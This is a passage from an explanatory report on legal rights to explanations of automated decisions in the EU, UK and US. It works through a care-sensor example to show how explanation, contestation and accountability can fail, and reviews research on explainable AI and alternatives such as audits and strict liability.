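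| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, plus a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation, a human contact and a review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

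The two directives work through national laws, so workers and borrowers may have to wait for their rights in countries that pass those laws late. The Platform Work Directive gives the strongest rights of the four. If a platform suspends a worker's account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account.

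Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in scope but gives people less. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person who considers that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit, public benefits and some insurance, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, but Article 86 includes no right to a review.

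The final text of the July 2026 amendment, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

People probably can't demand an explanation under Article 86 yet. On a plain reading, they can't do so until 2 December 2027, when the Section 1 rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply. The amended Article 111 also exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems already in use today could therefore stay exempt after December 2027, although the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

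The amendment also delayed deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. People would need this notice to use their right to an explanation. The duty is in Section 3, so it too starts in December 2027.

### The UK and the United States

The flat in the running example is in England, where the UK's version of the GDPR applies. According to Rijo, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or consent to make significant decisions by automated means. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for health data, which would include a record of missed medicine.

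In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, based on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It called the law "patchy and confused" and found that people often don't know when AI affects their rights. It also criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but are often less able to prevent harm. The committee recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, but recommendations alone give the resident no new rights.

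An older law, the Care Act 2014, may help her more. Under section 13, an English council that decides whether someone's needs qualify for care must give that person its decision and reasons in writing, whether or not software was involved. The council could give "repeated missed doses" as a reason without explaining how the system counted them, but the family would at least know what to dispute.

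US credit law takes a similar approach. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Applicants don't have to prove that a machine made the decision, which is often impossible for outsiders.

California's newer rule does depend on automation. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in certain significant decisions must, on request, explain the logic and the outcome. The rule covers decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance.

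### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The fine is the largest recent penalty for automated decisions, but it had little to do with the quality of explanations. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

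The European Data Protection Board published a summary of the authority's decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, on its website on 8 October. It lists two breaches. The first was of Article 22, and *Automated decisions* (2026), by France's regulator, CNIL, attributes that finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The second was of Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, including the logic involved, when they collect the data. The summary doesn't mention Article 15(1)(h), the right that CK used.

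Uber was therefore fined for letting software make the decisions and for telling drivers too little about the practice. Giving better reasons for each deactivation would not have remedied the first breach. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first and that drivers had received no warning. The summary gives one sum for both breaches, so it doesn't show how much of the fine was for the missing information. In 2023, the same authority fined Uber €10 million solely for failing to inform drivers.

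Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and pointing out that its policies include human reviews. According to the summary, the violations, which date from 2018 to 2022, have stopped. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The complaint succeeded, but the decision took six years.

### Four tests in everyday surroundings

**A care alert.** When the system reports a missed dose, the caregiver decides whether to phone. The alert isn't a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, so no one has a right to have it explained. Even if there were such a right, the caregiver could make a request only on her mother's behalf, because the data is about her mother.

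The resident can still use the ordinary right of access, which doesn't depend on a decision. In CK's case, the CJEU treated Dun & Bradstreet's credit profile of her as data she could request. By the same logic, the resident should be able to request the activity labels as well as the sensor readings. She would then know that the system had logged "cooking" at 8:10, but not why it had assigned that label.

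Her position changes if the council uses months of the software's labels to decide that she can no longer live alone. If staff simply adopt the software's conclusion, the rules on automated decisions apply. If they visit her and weigh the evidence themselves, those rules probably don't apply, and in England she would rely on the Care Act. In an EU country, Article 86 of the AI Act could eventually give her a right to an explanation even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public services.

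**An insurer's use of a fitness watch.** The watch's sleep score triggers no right to an explanation, and in most cases a shopping voucher for walking 10,000 steps doesn't either. An automatic refusal of life insurance would trigger the GDPR right, and a large price increase probably would too. The insurer would normally need explicit consent to base either decision on health data. The AI Act's list also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. California's new rule would not cover the life insurance refusal.

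Suppose a wrist scanner in an EU warehouse records that a worker was idle for eleven minutes. The record alone doesn't give her a right to an explanation. If software then docks her pay without a manager's involvement, the GDPR right probably applies. If a manager reads the record and gives her a warning, she may have to wait for Article 86 or rely on employment law. A delivery rider who works through an app and faces a similar penalty would have a clear right to an explanation once the Platform Work Directive is part of national law, even before Article 86 becomes usable, because the directive also covers decisions that software only supports.

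If a thermostat wrongly infers that a flat is empty and turns down the heating, the people at home may get cold, but they would struggle to show a significant effect in the legal sense. The EU's Data Act lets users of connected products get the data those products generate, such as temperatures and movement readings. It doesn't cover conclusions the manufacturer derives from that data, so users probably couldn't obtain the inference that nobody was home. A tenant might be able to show a significant effect if her landlord's software cut off her heating for suspected non-payment, since that decision could affect her health and her rights under the lease.

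A system that produces a label every half hour makes 17,520 inferences about the resident a year. If the council reviews her care once a year, at most one decision a year might give her a right to an explanation. That decision could depend on hundreds of the labels. The CJEU has not said whether an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" must include how the system produced each label.

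## From explanation to accountability: the steps and where they fail

Suppose the resident opens her medicine cabinet one morning to get a plaster and forgets her epilepsy tablets. The network labels the half hour "take medicine", so the rule sends no alert. That afternoon she has a seizure, falls and breaks her hip. Her daughter, the remote caregiver, finds the morning's tablets still in their box and complains to the council.

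For the council or the vendor to be accountable in Bovens's sense, six things have to happen:

1. Someone gives the daughter an account of what went wrong.
2. The account is true.
3. The people judging the case understand it.
4. They have a standard to judge it by.
5. The daughter can contest the account, or the conduct behind it.
6. Someone bears a consequence.

If each of the six steps succeeded 80% of the time once the earlier ones had, all six would succeed only 26% of the time. Making every account true would raise this to 33%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better explanation methods alone might change little.

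### Getting an account

The daughter got no alert, so she had no reason to ask for an explanation before the fall. She now has a reason but still no legal right to one, because the label was not a legally significant decision. The council may still answer her if its suppliers cooperate. The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*

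Some critics oppose a broad right to explanation because it would demand more of software than of human institutions, an objection that Huang and Grote (2026) discuss in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues had responded to this objection in 2017 by pointing out that the law tends to require reasons for a human decision only when the decision has affected someone, there are grounds to suspect a mistake, and an answer could change something.

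They proposed holding AI systems to roughly the same standard. A company would have to say which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. It could answer these questions without revealing how the model works internally. In the flat, the company would have to explain one disputed label out of the year's 17,520, which is manageable.

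### Whether the account is true

Suppose the vendor replies that the network logged a dose because the cabinet opened at 8:12 and someone was moving in the kitchen. This explanation makes the mistake look reasonable. Another explanation method might have ranked the time of day as the most important input, which would suggest that the network had learned when people usually take their tablets rather than how to tell whether they have taken them.

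Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that the vendor chooses which explanation to give. A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a vendor facing a complaint benefits from one that makes its system hard to challenge. Because explanation methods often disagree and there is rarely a single correct explanation, the vendor can pick a favourable one without saying anything false. Vendors can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

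The council could hire an examiner to check the vendor's explanation, but the examiner would have to run the network to check it properly. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the network would usually do better to test its decisions directly. For example, the examiner could run it on a hundred mornings when the cabinet opened but the tablets stayed in their box. The results would matter more to the daughter than whether the vendor had described one morning accurately. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator unwilling to leave companies any discretion has to forbid black boxes and favour models that are interpretable by design.

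*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a good argument against LIME but much weaker against a counterfactual, which comes from rerunning the network itself.

The paper also cites a 2017 article by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale for the claim that data protection rights are weak because they don't require faithful explanations. This claim is now largely out of date in the EU, where the CJEU ruled in 2025 that companies must explain what they "actually applied", though that is still hard to enforce.

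### Whether anyone understands it

The council's complaints officer may now have a list of sensors with scores. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of similar explanations, which highlighted the most influential fragments of a text. The lawyers were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars examined technical explanations of automated decisions, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. An interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) said that "explainable AI does not fit into the justification of legal decisions".

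In 2026 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of research meant to connect law and explainable AI. They found that most of it fails to connect them, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

The law has no single requirement for explanations, which is part of the difficulty. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, concluded that different areas of European law require different properties, and that existing methods do not fully provide them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) classifies faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified under one law, the EU AI Act, and then ranks explanation methods by how well they might comply. The ranking can help a vendor choose a method, but the complaints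 officer may still be unable to use the result.

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they let a company comply formally with its transparency duties while the customer learns nothing useful. The argument concerns credit scoring, where a bank might give a rejected applicant a set of weights. Górski would have the bank justify its decision by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, then arguing from them to the decision.

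Nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity, but a judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

In the flat example, a justification would have to give reasons for treating an open cabinet as evidence that a dose was taken, and the council's reasons for considering that evidence good enough for someone with epilepsy. The complaints officer could judge those reasons without understanding Shapley values.

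However, a justification can also be unfaithful. A bank could refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode, then give a plausible justification based on income. Górski wants justifications in addition to technical explanations, but would not show customers the model's exact workings, so they could not detect the false justification. To detect it, a regulator or court would need to see both the justification and the model's workings.

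In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) try to make technical explanations harder to misread. In one of their examples, a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account receives a counterfactual explanation that she should increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that having even more money would not count against her and that being two years older won't matter. She can't tell from the explanation whether either assumption is true of the bank's model.

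Their remedy is a card on which the provider must state what people may conclude. They made one for a decision tree that had produced advice for an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changing jobs might alter the decision.

A card for the flat could state that the network logs a dose whenever the cabinet is open for between ten seconds and five minutes, and that the system cannot detect whether anyone swallowed a tablet. If the daughter had read that when the council installed the sensors, she might have arranged a daily phone call. Someone independent would have to check the card, because the vendor would write it.

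### A standard to judge by

Even if the complaints officer understands exactly how the network decides, they may not know whether it should decide that way. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people usually settle this by intuition, asking whether the factors a model uses seem sensible. But machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, so people who rely on intuition may reject a sound rule or accept a wrong one. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document why they had built the model as they did, including their choice of data and goals.

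The rule "an open cabinet means a dose" treats access to the tablets as proof that someone took them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the assumption fails and how much harm follows, and an explanation of one morning doesn't show either.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, worked out what can be proved when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition. Suppose the network logged a dose when the cabinet was open for 20 seconds, and a counterfactual shows that it would have logged none at 18 seconds. Two mornings that similar should probably get the same label, so one of the labels must be wrong, but it could be the label for the hypothetical morning.

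They proved similar results for three common methods, assuming in each case that the person's intuition is correct.

| Method | Intuition it might contradict | What the contradiction can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar cases should get the same decision | The model decides some similar case wrongly |
| Anchors | Certain facts are enough to justify a decision | The model decides some similar case wrongly |
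| LIME | A higher income should not count against a borrower | The model gets the probability wrong for some similar case, perhaps without deciding it wrongly |

Almost every model makes a mistake somewhere, so none of this is enough to overturn a particular decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could be:

- **Wrong inputs.** The model used incorrect information about the person, and correcting it changes the decision.
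- **Missing evidence.** The model never received a relevant fact that would have changed the decision.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The developer could just as reasonably have used a different model, which would have decided differently.

To measure disagreement, the vendor could train 100 networks in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. Suppose 70 of them log a dose on the disputed morning and 30 do not. Whichever answer the sensor data support, at least 30 networks are wrong, so a network picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that morning. In general, the minimum chance of error is

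θ = min(share of models that decide one way, share that decide the other way)

If all 100 networks give the same output, θ is zero, but that output could still be wrong. Even an output that the sensor data support can be false, for example if it indicates that the resident has taken their tablets when the tablets are still in the box.

Those tablets are the missing evidence, and the daughter can use them to show that the label was false without explaining the network. She still needs to establish whether the vendor or the council fell short. If the contract allows the system to overlook one forgotten dose in ten, this may have been one of them. If the contract sets no limit, the complaints officer has no standard for judging the error and can decide almost anything.

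### Contesting it

An explanation that is too weak to overturn a decision may still be strong enough to prompt a review of that decision. Huang and Grote distinguish these two standards and consider an explanation useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept that an error in a similar case can be a starting point, though they consider it a very weak signal.

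Counterfactuals give much better grounds for complaint when the outcome depended on something that should not have counted at all. A job applicant who would have got an interview if he were white, with everything else unchanged, has a serious complaint however accurate the model is overall. The result from Freiesleben and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they set discrimination aside and asked only whether explanations can show that a prediction was wrong.

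But the applicant first has to learn of that counterfactual. The employer may tell him only that another year of experience would have got him an interview, which may be equally true. A thorough check also has to cover every combination of such attributes, because changing both race and sex might alter the outcome even if changing either one alone does not. Three attributes have seven combinations, and ten have 1,023.

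Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual about that figure. If the bank showed her its record, she could check every entry. Similarly, a daily list of logged doses would have let the resident's daughter compare the system's record with the tablets.

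Edwards and Veale objected in 2017 mainly that individual rights leave the work to the person harmed, who may lack the time and expertise to use them. The daughter would have to learn about baselines and sensor logs while her mother recovers from a broken hip. Explanations reduced people's intention to appeal in the Dublin court experiment that ResponseSource publicised, so a considerate explanation might also persuade her to give up.

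Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. A case worker might ask whether the network would still have logged a dose if the cabinet had stayed shut. If so, the cabinet had little effect on the network's output. The limit is needed because unrestricted queries could let someone copy the model or extract private information. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

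Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a similar proposal and examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases with a final outcome, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. People who got a precise but unusable explanation, such as "your score was 42" with no pass mark, did about as badly as those who got none.

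Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access causes success. The definitions probably widen the gap too. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that are likely to have stronger cases anyway. Of the cases without access, another 17 were still unresolved, more than had ended. The figures therefore can't show how much getting the logs would improve the daughter's chances, but she could hardly build a case without them.

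### Bearing a consequence

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that seeing inside a system does not give people the power to change it. They warned that exposing misconduct can backfire, because people become more cynical if the misconduct continues.

Six of Stewart's cases, all against online platforms, support them. The courts had full evidence of how the algorithms worked, but the plaintiffs lost every time because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Better explanations would not have helped these plaintiffs, though six cases are too few to generalise from.

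Stewart also describes forums that uphold a complaint without correcting anything, such as a credit bureau that admits an error and leaves it in the record. The council could likewise accept that the resident missed her tablets but keep the false "take medicine" label in the history it uses to review her care.

In the example of the flat, the council has the most practical power over the vendor, because it can withhold payment or end the contract. But it also chose the system, so a finding against the vendor may embarrass the council. The daughter can complain to both, and each can blame the other. Unless an ombudsman, regulator or court can settle the matter, she could end up with a complete and accurate explanation but no remedy.

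### What can work without an explanation

The Dutch authority could fine Uber without an explanation of any individual suspension. Several other approaches also need little or no explanation of individual outputs, but each leaves questions that only an explanation can answer.

| Approach | What it could establish about the flat | What would still need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | How often the system logs doses that nobody took | Why it does so, and what to repair |
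| Proof of following stated rules | That the vendor used the network and settings it had committed to | Why those were suitable |
| Testing before use | How well the system works under the test conditions | Whether it relies on something that will fail elsewhere |
| Incident reporting | That similar failures have happened in other homes | Whether they have the same cause |
| Strict liability | Who must pay, without proof of carelessness | Whether a defect caused the injury |

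**Outcome audits** have already succeeded in law. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached a $365,000 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had systematically rejected older applicants. Stewart attributes this success to the pattern in the software's outputs across many applicants, which no single rejected applicant could have seen.

The council could run its own audit by counting leftover tablets in 50 homes for a month. If residents missed 100 doses and the system logged 20 of those as taken, it overlooks about a fifth of missed doses. The complaints officer could compare that figure with the contract. It would not show why the system overlooked this resident's missed dose, and the error rate could be much higher than the average in homes where people keep plasters in the medicine cabinet.

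An organisation can use cryptography to **prove that it followed its own rules**. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an organisation publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule before it makes any decisions. The commitment fixes the rule without revealing it. The organisation can later show that a particular decision came from that rule by using a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

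The vendor could prove in this way, without revealing trade secrets, that it had not replaced the network after the accident. But a network that mistakes every open cabinet for a dose would pass the same check as a good one. Someone with authority would still have to examine the rule and ask the vendor to defend it.

**Testing before use** puts the work on the people best able to do it. Huang and Grote note that ordinary people cannot be expected to establish whether a model is reliable, and that developers and the organisations using it should have to. But the results apply only if conditions in people's homes resemble those in the test. If everyone in the trial took their tablets at eight, a network that relied mostly on the clock would do very well, but would then log false doses for anyone who was in the kitchen at eight for another reason.

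A good tester might find this by changing the times, but would first have to suspect the clock. Feature scores could point to it, much as LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier was relying on message headers. Finding such faults is probably the strongest case for explanation methods. Developers and auditors want to find the fault, can try several methods and can test whatever the scores suggest, so an imperfect explanation can still help them. Even here, some researchers whom Huang and Grote cite think better data preparation and automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs would prevent such failures more efficiently.

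**Incident reporting** could show that the same thing had happened in other homes. But someone has to notice an error to report it, so most reports of false "take medicine" labels would probably come from homes where someone got hurt. Investigators would still have to find the cause of each incident.

**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The daughter would not need to show that the vendor was negligent, and the vendor would have a financial reason to reduce errors whether or not anyone could explain them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to produce evidence as ordered by a court, the court can presume that the product was defective.

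The directive does not cover England, and even in an EU country the daughter would normally have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the fall. The vendor could argue that an alert at ten o'clock would have come too late to prevent the seizure. To answer that, the daughter would need a neurologist's opinion and records of how quickly she had responded to earlier alerts.
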